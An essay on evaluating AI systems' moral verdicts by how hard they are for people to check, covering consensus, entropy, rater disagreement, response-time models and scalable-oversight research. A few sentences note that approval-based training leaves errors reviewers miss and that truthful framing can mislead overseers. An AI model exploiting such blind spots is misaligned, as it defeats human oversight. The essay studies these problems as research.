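# Sorting AI value judgments by how hard they are to check

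## What it means for a value judgment to be hard to check

A value judgment is a verdict on what someone ought to do, or on whether something they did was acceptable. People now ask AI systems for such verdicts on family quarrels, medical choices and public policy. Researchers test the systems by comparing their answers to moral questions with human answers, and they often report the result as a single average. The average can mislead because people can judge some questions far better than others. A system may do well on the easy questions, which are also the cheapest to collect, and badly on the rest, and readers couldn't tell from the average. One remedy is to sort the questions by how hard they are for people to check and score each group separately, which requires a measurable stand-in for difficulty.

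Questions that are hard to check matter because developers train and test their models on questions where people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but users then rely on the models for questions where people cannot. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers have proposed several methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using them in production.

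*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the result. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but people judge some of them easily. Everyone recognises a picture of a bus, for example, though hardly anyone could specify what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgment on them is "systematically flawed". Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the work of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and of Einstein in 1905 forced them to drop it. The paper is about safety research, not moral advice, but most value judgments are fuzzy in its sense. It is an open question how many of them people judge reliably and how many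 they get systematically wrong.

There is some evidence that training on easy questions helps models answer hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave language models only easy examples and tested them on hard questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. The models usually improved 70 to 100% as much as they would have with hard examples. But the experiment depended on having an answer key for the hard questions. Nobody has one for moral questions, so anyone repeating the experiment on value judgments must first decide what to use instead.

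### Checkability as a probability

Some terms are needed to state the problem exactly. A *case* is one situation or question that calls for a value judgment, together with the AI's answer where there is one. A *rater* is a person who judges the case. The *reference verdict* is the judgment against which an evaluator scores the AI, and it is always relative to a stated standard, such as the majority view. *Checkability* is then a probability:

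C(x, O, B) = P(a rater of kind O, with budget B, reaches the reference verdict on case x)

O might stand for members of the public, transplant surgeons or moral philosophers. B covers whatever the rater has to work with, including time, information and help from software. Engels and colleagues (2025) also wrote oversight as a probability. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they studied how the chance of successful oversight varies with the capability gap between the overseer and the AI.

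An experiment on kidney allocation provides numbers for the formula. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people recruited online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life, supported two elderly dependents and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, supported one dependent and had waited seven. B would also be able to work longer hours after the transplant, but was overweight, while A was not. Raters chose A 63.2% of the time. For a lay rater with a few seconds to decide, checkability is therefore about 0.63 if A is the reference verdict, but the same choices make it about 0.37 if B is.

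It matters whether such a number is above or below 0.5. With two possible verdicts, a rater who guesses will match the reference verdict half the time. If checkability is 0.6, the majority of 101 independent raters will match it about 98% of the time. If checkability is 0.4, the majority will match it only about 2% of the time. Adding raters therefore helps when their errors are scattered, but makes a wrong majority more likely when most of them tend to make the same error.

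The number depends on who the raters are, though expertise does not raise it to 1. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that people with or studying for doctorates make errors on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems, even though those problems have objective answers. The number also depends on the resources raters have. Anthropic's researchers gave people exam questions from many academic subjects, and reading-comprehension questions under a time limit. Participants did substantially better when they could chat with an unreliable AI assistant than they did unaided, and also better than the assistant did alone.

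How hard a value judgment is to check also depends on the answer being judged. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval rewards whatever looks right to reviewers, so the surviving errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that the framing of evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it, even when the evidence is truthful. A question that people judge well on their own may therefore become hard to check when it is paired with a fluent but mistaken answer.

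No one can observe checkability directly. To estimate it for a case, an evaluator needs many raters and a reference verdict, but the hardest cases have no reference verdict. Evaluators therefore use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that they hope rises or falls with checkability. They then group cases with similar proxy values into a *stratum* and score each stratum separately. Hase and colleagues did this for their exam questions with seven proxies, including school grade, an expert's difficulty rating and question length. For some of these, they counted the bottom 30% of the range as easy and the top 30% as hard. The proxies differed considerably from one another, so no single one can be assumed to measure difficulty itself.

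### Three standards for the reference verdict

The simplest reference verdict is the one that most people give. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presents Delphi, an early AI system for everyday moral questions, trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. The paper traces this approach to a decision procedure for ethics that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, although Rawls wanted the considered judgments of competent judges rather than a poll. An evaluator can use the majority view without believing that moral questions have correct answers, because what most people think is a fact about a population. An evaluator who does believe in correct answers can also use it, if they assume that crowds tend to find them. Either way, the evaluator must say which population's majority counts.

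Oddly, this standard means that the raters as a group cannot be wrong if they come from the population that sets the verdict and work under the same conditions. Their checkability is then the consensus score, the share of raters who give the more popular verdict, which ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, object to the majority label for another reason. They hold that moral dilemmas rarely have a single correct answer, so they compare the whole split of human verdicts with the split a model produces over repeated runs. That is a coherent way to score a model, but it leaves no verdict for an individual rater to reach, so checkability in the sense above no longer applies.

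Considered judgment is a more demanding standard, because the reference verdict is what people would conclude after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter over. To help with the facts, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) recommends that whoever sets priorities among patients be able to get expert advice, for example on the prognosis of someone whose skin cancer is in remission. To allow for reflection, *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over time, so that their answers are more likely to express deeply held views than fleeting ones. Repeated asking filters out moods, but it adds no information and can leave stable prejudices in place.

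To use considered judgment, an evaluator has to assume that people can be mistaken by their own standards, in ways they would correct on reflection. This requires each person's reflection to reach a stable verdict, and a single verdict for everybody requires different people to reach the same one, but neither requires moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of how lay people would allocate kidneys, questions even the assumption that people have stable, well-defined moral preferences. Boerstler and colleagues' results partly support this doubt. They showed each rater the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On the pair above, raters gave their own more usual verdict 85.8% of the time on average, compared with 99% or more on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed.

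An evaluator may instead turn to a panel of experts. This assumes that some people judge moral questions better than others or, more modestly, that they know more of the relevant considerations. The stronger assumption fits best with the view that moral questions have better and worse answers regardless of what most people think. The weaker one underlies MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote scoring rubrics. An AI's answer earns points for the considerations and reasoning steps it contains, as well as for its verdict. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) found that 44% of the rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that rubrics must be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. A low score can therefore reflect how the experts wrote the rubric as well as the quality of the answer.

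### Four properties and a case for each

When people call a moral question hard, they may mean that others disagree about it, that it takes a long time to think through, that it requires specialist knowledge, or that a great deal depends on it. A question can have any of these properties without the others, and none of them is the same as being hard to check.

A case is *contested* when people disagree about it. Russo and colleagues took their dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved wrongly. One post came from someone who would not pay for a brother's graduate school. Suppose raters split almost evenly on it, as they did on 324 of the 1,618 dilemmas in the dataset, where the consensus score was between 0.5 and 0.6. The case would be contested even though anyone can have a view on it without training and the consequences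 stay within one family. More checking might not help. Hase and colleagues list disagreement among the signs of a hard question, but they mean disagreement about the solution among people who agree that an objective one exists. Raters who differ over the brother's fees may not agree that there is an objective answer.

The choice between the two kidney patients is an example of a case that is *slow to judge*. Raters took an average of 9.8 seconds to decide, compared with 7.5 to 7.8 seconds for the three pairs on which they nearly all agreed. The gap is small, and raters also disagreed about the kidney patients, so we can't separate slowness from disagreement using these figures alone. But a case can be slow to judge without being contested. A long contract with an unfair clause buried in it may take an hour to judge, though everyone who finds the clause may object to it.

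Some cases depend on *specialist knowledge*, such as whether a research protocol is ethical. In England, committees of up to 18 medical professionals and lay people decide this, and they review about six studies in a four-hour meeting. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes of 15 committees that all reviewed the same trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. To judge this trial, a rater has to know whether a placebo control makes sense for such a treatment, whether the supply of herbs is pure and properly regulated, and what counts as storing human tissue under British law. Nine committees gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes before deciding, and six gave an unfavourable one.

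Specialist knowledge did not lead the committees to agree, though they may have split partly because they could not question the researchers. In a separate exercise, 12 committees reviewed a trial of feeding during blood transfusions in preterm infants, and this time the researchers could reply. Ten committees asked for written responses, and eight of those ten then approved the trial.

The last case is *high in stakes*. A government asks an AI system whether to begin geoengineering by releasing particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) describes some of the moral difficulties. Cooling may help some regions and harm others, stopping suddenly could cause its own shock, and the mere prospect of cooling may weaken efforts to cut emissions. According to *Who decides?* (2026), by the British public research funder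 ARIA, scientists also do not yet sufficiently understand how well such methods work or what else they would do. ARIA describes three simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. The players could not agree on how to govern the technology in any of the simulations.

High stakes do not by themselves make a case hard to check. Whether to warn a town that a dam is about to fail is a matter of life and death, and anyone can answer it. High stakes do make mistakes more harmful and, in the geoengineering case, harder to learn from. Physicists could give up the aether when experiments contradicted it, but a government that acts on bad advice about the stratosphere may alter the weather in other countries before anyone finds the error.

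### Two statistics for agreement

The consensus score describes a single case. To measure how much raters agree across a set of cases, researchers need to correct for chance agreement. Two raters who each randomly call 95% of cases acceptable will still agree on 90.5% of them on average. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) surveys the statistics that make this correction.

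Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is calculated as κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e), where A_o is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random in their own usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters agree on 70 cases in 100, and chance would give 54, kappa is about 0.35.

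Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement as α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the disagreement observed within cases and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance from the pool of all verdicts, regardless of rater. It works with any number of raters and with missing verdicts, and it can treat "approve" and "reject" as further apart than "approve" and "approve with changes".

A high value of either statistic shows that raters understand the task in the same way, but not that they are right. Artstein and Poesio remark that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

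## Disagreement among raters as a measure of difficulty

Disagreement is the easiest proxy for difficulty to obtain, because anyone who collects several verdicts on each case has already measured it. It also limits how high checkability can be. If a case has one reference verdict and raters split 55 to 45 between two options, at least 45% of them have missed it, so checkability for raters of that kind, under those conditions, is about 0.55 at best. A high consensus score doesn't guarantee high checkability, however, because the majority may be wrong.

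### Measuring a split

The consensus score is 0.95 for a 95/5 split and 0.55 for a 55/45 split. The main alternative is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, used it to compare two tasks they had given to online workers:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of raters who choose one of the two verdicts. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 at an even split. For a 95/5 split, the two terms are 0.070 and 0.216, so the entropy is about 0.29. For a 55/45 split, they are 0.474 and 0.518, so the entropy is about 0.99.

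With two verdicts, the consensus score and entropy rank cases in the same order, so an evaluator can sort by either. The choice matters more for averages, because entropy hardly changes near an even split and is still 0.93 at 65/35. With three verdicts, the rankings can differ. Splits of 50/50/0 and 50/25/25 both have a consensus score of 0.5, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5. Either number is only an estimate, and a poor one with few raters. Five people drawn at random from an evenly divided public will split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 more than a third of the time.

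### Why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because some have made a mistake, because they lack a relevant fact, because the question is vague, or because they have different values. All four could affect how raters judge the post about the brother's graduate school. In the version Russo and colleagues print, the writer can afford to help but has two children. A rater who misses that the writer has the money has made a mistake. If the writer once promised to pay and the post leaves this out, raters lack a relevant fact. If some raters take "wrong" to mean unkind and others a breach of duty, they are answering different questions. Raters who agree on all of this may still differ over what people owe their relatives. One of the printed replies puts the writer's children first, while another puts the brother first because "family comes first".

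Better checking removes only mistakes and gaps in information. More time and facts do not help with a vague question. Someone has to rewrite it, and the rewritten question is strictly a different case. More time and facts also do not make people with different values agree, although they may show that the difference was smaller than it looked.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement in language data, distinguishes systematic from random variation. Systematic variation recurs when similar people judge the same case again, while random variation does not. The survey cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so part of a split between raters may come from individuals being inconsistent.

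How common each cause is depends on the task. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, studied tweets that five online workers had labelled as offensive or not. A linguist read 1,518 tweets on which the workers had split three to two and recorded the most likely cause of each disagreement. The linguist attributed 996 to subjectivity, such as raters' politics or their tolerance for swearing, 302 to ambiguity, such as sarcasm, 218 to missing information and only 2 to carelessness. Carelessness was rare partly because strict quality control had already excluded careless workers. These attributions are uncertain, because a second linguist who labelled 200 of the tweets agreed only moderately with the first (kappa 0.59), and about 40% of the tweets seemed to have more than one cause of disagreement.

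The linguist also labelled 1,056 tweets with four-to-one splits. Subjectivity accounted for 67% of these and 66% of the closer splits, and missing information for 13% and 14%, so in this dataset the size of a split was almost no help in predicting its cause. An evaluator who sorts by consensus score will get groups that differ in how much people disagree, but each group may contain a similar mix of cases that further checking would settle and cases that it would not.

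Mistakes play a larger part in disagreements over the data that developers use to train chatbots, where people compare two answers to the same request. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in two such datasets. Errors in the answers, which some raters may miss or mind less than others, played a part in 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. Unclear requests played a part in 20% and 22%. Many disagreements involved taste, with raters differing over how long the answer should be in 38% and 44% of cases. Some disagreements fell into more than one category.

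Training can erase information about disagreement among raters. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. One reward model in the study scored answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, and still differed by 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A chatbot trained on such scores learns to answer contested requests almost as decisively as settled ones.

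Most of these examples concern tone or taste, and moral disagreements may have a different mix of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that many moral disputes rest on disagreements about facts, such as disputes over the death penalty between people who disagree about its effects. It calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist even in the best conditions people could hope for, where no one is biased or lacks evidence.

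One possible example of radical disagreement comes from research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who attributed certain kinds of violence in the American South to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Some philosophers doubt that more facts would lead Southerners and Northerners to agree about such responses, while others reply that systematic reflection might. The entry concludes that it is too early to estimate confidently how much moral disagreement is radical, partly because philosophers have not settled what counts as a shortcoming. For example, many think that emotion distorts moral judgment, but some think that emotion can also inform it.

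An evaluator can get some evidence by having raters check further and seeing whether they disagree less. Schaekermann and colleagues put workers who disagreed into groups of up to three, let them argue by text chat, and then asked each to decide again. The workers could also declare the case irresolvable. One task was to spot sarcasm in product reviews. The other, which had a written definition, was to judge whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Average entropy was 0.85 for sarcasm and 0.61 for places.

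Groups were less likely to reach agreement when their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the study's statistical model, the odds of agreement were about a ninth as high when everyone in a group blamed personal taste as when nobody did. But agreement after a discussion does not prove that someone has corrected a mistake. Groups agreed more often when one member did most of the talking, so some people may have given in. Workers also could not reliably predict which cases would divide people. Their predictions were 61% accurate for places and no better than chance for sarcasm, so it is better to ask several raters to judge a case than to ask one rater to guess how much others will disagree.

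*Judgment Sieve* (Chen, 2023) presents a method that measures ambiguity and disagreement separately, then gives raters more context to reduce ambiguity or a chance to deliberate to reduce disagreement. Among the most uncertain tenth of cases, ambiguity fell by 21.4% when people rated how similar two words were and by 25.7% when they rated how toxic online comments were. Disagreement fell by 22.2% for word similarity but only 11.2% for toxicity, the more value-laden judgment.

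### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues sorted cases by how much raters disagreed and then scored AI models on each group. They collected 22,451 posts from the Reddit forum, written in the second half of 2024, along with 684,360 replies. They kept only replies that judged the poster to be in the right or in the wrong, which made up 98.6% of the total. This excluded the forum's other verdicts, including "not enough information", which would have been direct evidence that raters lacked a fact.

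The researchers worried that models might have seen the forum in training and that models tend to side with whoever is telling the story. They therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each post as a neutral account. They kept only the 7.2% of rewritten posts that the same model did not identify as coming from the forum in any of three attempts. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

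So people judged the original posts, while the models judged the rewritten ones. In a check with 100 participants, readers of the rewritten posts gave the same answers about the main facts as readers of the originals 86 to 92% of the time. This suggests that the rewrites kept the outline of each story, though a lost detail could still change a close verdict.

Rewriting posts to remove the writer's own framing brought the models' verdicts much closer to people's in some cases where people agreed. The researchers measured the distance between human and model verdicts with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On the original posts, it was 0.12 when more than 90% of people supported the writer, but over 0.35 when more than 90% were against. After rewriting, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. Both groups had the same high consensus scores, so by that measure they were equally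 easy for people, but the original posts in the second group were harder for the models.

For the main comparison, the researchers put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgments. They then took the difference between the two shares of "acceptable" verdicts:

Δ = |P_human(acceptable) − P_model(acceptable)|

If 55% of people find the conduct acceptable and a model calls it acceptable in 90% of its answers, Δ is 0.35. The average Δ over all dilemmas was 0.25 for the best single models, from OpenAI, and 0.28 for Anthropic's Claude models. A "council" that pooled all the models' answers did best, at 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender did not improve on the OpenAI models' ordinary answers.

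The researchers then sorted the dilemmas into five bins by consensus score, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0, with 323 or 324 dilemmas in each. Models matched people well in the top bin. Where people were almost evenly split, the average gap rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the OpenAI models. On those dilemmas, the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, and it was usually "acceptable", according to the 2025 preprint by Russo and colleagues. It is unclear whether people also chose "acceptable" more often overall, because the preprint reports that 63% of human judgments were "acceptable" and 27% "unacceptable", while the conference version reverses these figures. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gaps may differ for current ones.

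The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most frequent values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the ten that people mentioned most. The researchers tried to correct this by giving the model a different set of values for each answer, drawn from the reasons people gave on similar topics. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 in the most contested bin. On 300 new dilemmas it fell from 0.24 to 0.11.

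### The majority-verdict baseline

Higher error on cases where people disagree more doesn't by itself show that models get worse at moral judgment as cases get harder. Consider a model that always gives the majority verdict. When 95% of people find some conduct acceptable, the model says "acceptable" and is off by 0.05. When 55% do, it gives the same answer and is off by 0.45. Its error is always 1 minus the consensus score, so it rises as people disagree more.

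The table shows what this imaginary model would score on the dataset, assuming that the consensus scores in each bin average to the bin's midpoint. The last column is for a model that ignores the dilemma and divides its answers evenly.

| Consensus score | Dilemmas | Gap if always the majority verdict | Gap if always an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 323 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 323 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
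| 0.7–0.8 | 324 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 324 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 324 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| All | 1,618 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Near an even split, the real models' gap of 0.30 to 0.34 is smaller than the baseline's 0.45. Any model that gave the same verdict every time would be off by at least 0.40 on every dilemma in that bin, so the real models must have varied their answers on many of these dilemmas. They reproduced more of the human split than a model that followed the majority would have.

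The OpenAI models' overall average gap is 0.25, the same as for the baseline of always following the majority. Since the models did better than the baseline on the most contested dilemmas, they must have done worse where people agreed more, which is the opposite of what the rising gap suggests. Their average gap in the other four bins works out to about 0.23, against 0.20 for the baseline.

Chance also adds to the gap, especially near an even split. If a model's 32 answers and the 32 human verdicts came from the same evenly divided population, the two shares would still differ by about 0.10 on average. The average difference would be about 0.04 for a population divided 95 to 5.

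The researchers also varied the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are. With randomness at its minimum, GPT-4o-mini's overall gap rose from 0.25 to 0.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.29 to 0.41. Some of the apparent match with human disagreement therefore came from randomness in the models' answers. The higher figures are well above the baseline's 0.25, so the models must have sided with the minority on a fair number of dilemmas rather than just repeating the majority view.

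The even-split column gives the gap that would result from splitting answers evenly without reading the dilemmas. In the most contested bin, the attempt to diversify the models' values does no better than this, with a gap of 0.05. Its overall gap, however, is 0.08, far smaller than the even split's 0.25, so the method does more than make answers random.

The finding that models fail to reproduce the range of human opinion still holds, but the widening gap is weak evidence about the quality of their verdicts. To find out whether a model judges contested cases worse, an evaluator should report the majority-verdict baseline for each bin and, separately, how often the model's usual verdict matches the majority's.

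### Disagreement among models

Asking 32 people about every case is expensive, and some researchers use AI models as raters instead. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model judged every scenario three times with its reasoning mode on and three times with it off or at the lowest setting available. In reasoning mode, a model works through a problem at greater length before it answers.

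With reasoning off, all five models reached the same verdict on 79 scenarios, and at least one differed on the other 21. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 for the full set but only 0.08 for the disputed scenarios, which is close to chance. Switching reasoning on raised the overall figure only slightly, to 0.79. On the disputed scenarios, alpha rose to 0.23, and the average number of model pairs that agreed, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Agreement increased on ten of these scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. The evidence for an improvement is weak, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36. On the 79 agreed scenarios, alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.95 because four of them now had one differing verdict each.

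Madur acknowledges that the large contrast between the two groups is partly tautological. Alpha has to be 1 on scenarios chosen because the models agreed, and it has to be low on the disputed ones. With five models, a single dissenter means that four of the ten pairs disagree, so observed disagreement on the disputed scenarios is at least 0.4. With two verdicts, the disagreement expected by chance is at most about 0.5, so alpha cannot exceed about 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. The informative figure is the number of disputed scenarios, 21 in 100.

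The selection also affects the apparent benefit of reasoning. A three-to-two split has four agreeing pairs, the lowest number possible, so agreement on those scenarios cannot fall, while agreement on unanimous scenarios cannot rise. Random changes to a few verdicts will therefore tend to raise agreement in the disputed group and lower it in the agreed group, as happened here. Repeating the test with reasoning off would show how much of the shift to expect from chance. Some shift is likely, since models contradicted themselves across the three repeats on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

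The amount of reasoning also varied. Claude averaged 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while Qwen averaged 2,639. The study therefore compares five quite different treatments under one name.

Which scenarios count as disputed depends heavily on which models are on the panel. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs implies that about 15 of the 21 disputed scenarios had a single dissenter. The paper lists the individual votes for 13 of the 21, and nine of those had a single dissenter. One of the nine is the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Only Gemini found this permissible, so without Gemini the scenario would count as agreed. Adding a model can turn agreed scenarios into disputed ones, but not the reverse.

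It is also unclear whether the scenarios that divide models are the ones that divide people. Madur wrote the scenarios and collected no human verdicts on them. In the paper's discussion, Madur mentions torture in a ticking-bomb scenario and gene editing of human embryos among the disputed cases, but neither is in the paper's list of the 21. If the list is right, all five models agreed on two questions that people argue about fiercely. Their agreement may come from similar training data, and Madur suggests that models may have memorised standard answers to famous dilemmas. Models that learned from the same texts are not independent raters and may share the same mistakes.

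Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph assuring the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores and kept requests where it was at least 1.5. After thinning out similar requests, they had 43,960 cases based on disagreement among all twelve models, 26,295 based on the five OpenAI models alone, and 20,790 based on the five Claude models alone.

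In this study, disagreement was mainly a sign of unclear instructions. OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, and three AI judges checked five OpenAI models' answers against them. The judges flagged all five answers as actual or possible violations for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but for 5.1% of requests on which the five models disagreed. The researchers read such cases and found rules that contradicted each other or allowed several readings. The judges often disagreed as well, partly because they interpreted the rules differently. These findings are useful to whoever rewrites the rules, but a request can expose a gap in a company's rules and still be easy for people to judge. For example, most people would probably say that nobody should promise the board a saving that may not happen.

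Some researchers use disagreement among models only to discard easy cases. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) wanted difficult ethical dilemmas for *Me, Myself, and π*, which tests whether models can predict their own choices. They generated dilemmas automatically and kept those on which three AI judges had a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.2. This statistic measures how far apart the judges' probabilities for the two options are, and it is 0 when the probabilities are identical. As intended, the filter removes dilemmas on which all three judges give the same option a high probability. But it also removes dilemmas on which every judge is uncertain and gives each option a probability of 50%, because the divergence is then 0 too.

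## Time needed to reach a judgment

Raters are easy to time because software can log how long each answer takes, but "time" can mean three things. Response time is the number of seconds a rater takes to choose. Investigation time is the minutes or hours it takes to find out what matters, such as the roughly 40 minutes an English research ethics committee has for each study. The third meaning is the time limit beyond which raters stop becoming more accurate.

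This limit matters for checkability because the budget B in C(x, O, B) includes time. Suppose an evaluator gives separate groups of raters ten seconds, ten minutes and an hour to judge the same case, and plots the share of each group that reaches the reference verdict. For the contract with a buried unfair clause, the share might be close to 0 after ten seconds and 0.9 after an hour. For an evenly contested dilemma, it might be 0.5 at both times. Accuracy levels off later for the contract, even though the contract is the case people can check. An evaluator therefore needs to know both when accuracy levels off and how high it is by then.

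Investigation time measures how long it takes to reach the flat part of the curve, provided the investigator stops there. Response time measures only how long raters chose to spend, but researchers have studied it far more closely, partly because psychologists have a precise model of it.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as a build-up of noisy evidence. Imagine a rater deciding whether some conduct is acceptable. The rater keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero. The total drifts towards one verdict at an average rate v, while random noise pushes it up and down. If it reaches +a, the rater answers "acceptable". If it reaches −a first, the rater answers "unacceptable". The total at time t is

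E(t) = vt + B(t)

where B(t) is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance after t units of time is t. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) interprets the size of v as the strength of the rater's preference and a as the rater's caution, because a cautious rater needs more evidence before answering. With noise of this size, two formulas follow:

P(favoured verdict) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

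mean decision time = (a / v) tanh(av)

When v is 0, the rater favours neither verdict and the mean time is a². The table gives the results for a = 1, in arbitrary units of time.

| Drift v | Chance of the favoured verdict | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

A rater with a strong preference answers quickly and nearly always the same way. If all raters share the same v and a, the probability that any one of them gives the favoured verdict is also the expected consensus score for a large group. Speed and agreement then both reflect v, so they are not independent evidence that a case is easy.

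Quick raters can be wrong, and speed does not show which raters are mistaken. With v and a fixed, the model implies that raters who choose the less favoured verdict take as long on average as the others.

The model fits at least some moral choices. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, had 53 students in Zurich rate 73 pictures for how serious a moral violation each showed. The students then saw pairs of pictures and had three seconds to pick the worse violation. In other rounds, they picked the picture that covered more of its background. The same version of the model, in which drift is proportional to the difference between the two pictures, fitted both tasks best. Students were slower and less accurate when the difference was smaller. In the moral task, a choice counted as accurate if it matched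 the student's own earlier ratings, so the experiment measured whether people could apply their standards quickly and didn't test whether those standards were sound.

Longer dilemmas show a similar pattern. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, asked undergraduates whether it was appropriate to harm a few people for a greater good in 20 dilemmas. From their published figures, the correlation between consensus score and mean decision time works out to −0.73, so students tended to take longer on the dilemmas that divided them. There were large exceptions, such as "Donation" and "Modified Lifeboat". In each, 67% of students approved of the action, but they took an average of 7.6 seconds to decide on the first and 3.7 seconds on the second.

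Cummins and Cummins also compared their results with those of an earlier study that used 18 of the same dilemmas. The shares of approving verdicts correlated at 0.95 across the two studies, but the decision times correlated at only 0.47. "Donation" had taken 4.8 seconds in the earlier study.

*Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024) reports that people often decided faster between values at the core of their morality than between values they cared less about, so a slow choice is not necessarily a serious one. In the model, core values seem to produce a higher drift.

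### What response times add to preferences

Time does carry extra information when raters differ from one another. If every rater has a drift of only 0.1 towards "acceptable", about 55% will choose it, in a mean time of 1.00. If instead 55% of raters have a drift of 2 towards "acceptable" and the other 45% have an equally strong drift towards "unacceptable", about 55% will again choose "acceptable", but in a mean time of 0.48. The consensus score is the same for an undecided public and a divided one, so only response time distinguishes them. A quick, even split hints at opposed convictions that more checking may not change.

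Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences have also become interested in response times, because the usual data record which of two answers a rater preferred, but not by how much. Choices are especially uninformative when preferences are strong. If v doubles from 2 to 4, the chance that a rater chooses the favoured answer rises only from 0.98 to nearly 1, which would be hard to detect with a few dozen raters, but the mean time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that response times helped most for strong preferences and added little for weak ones.

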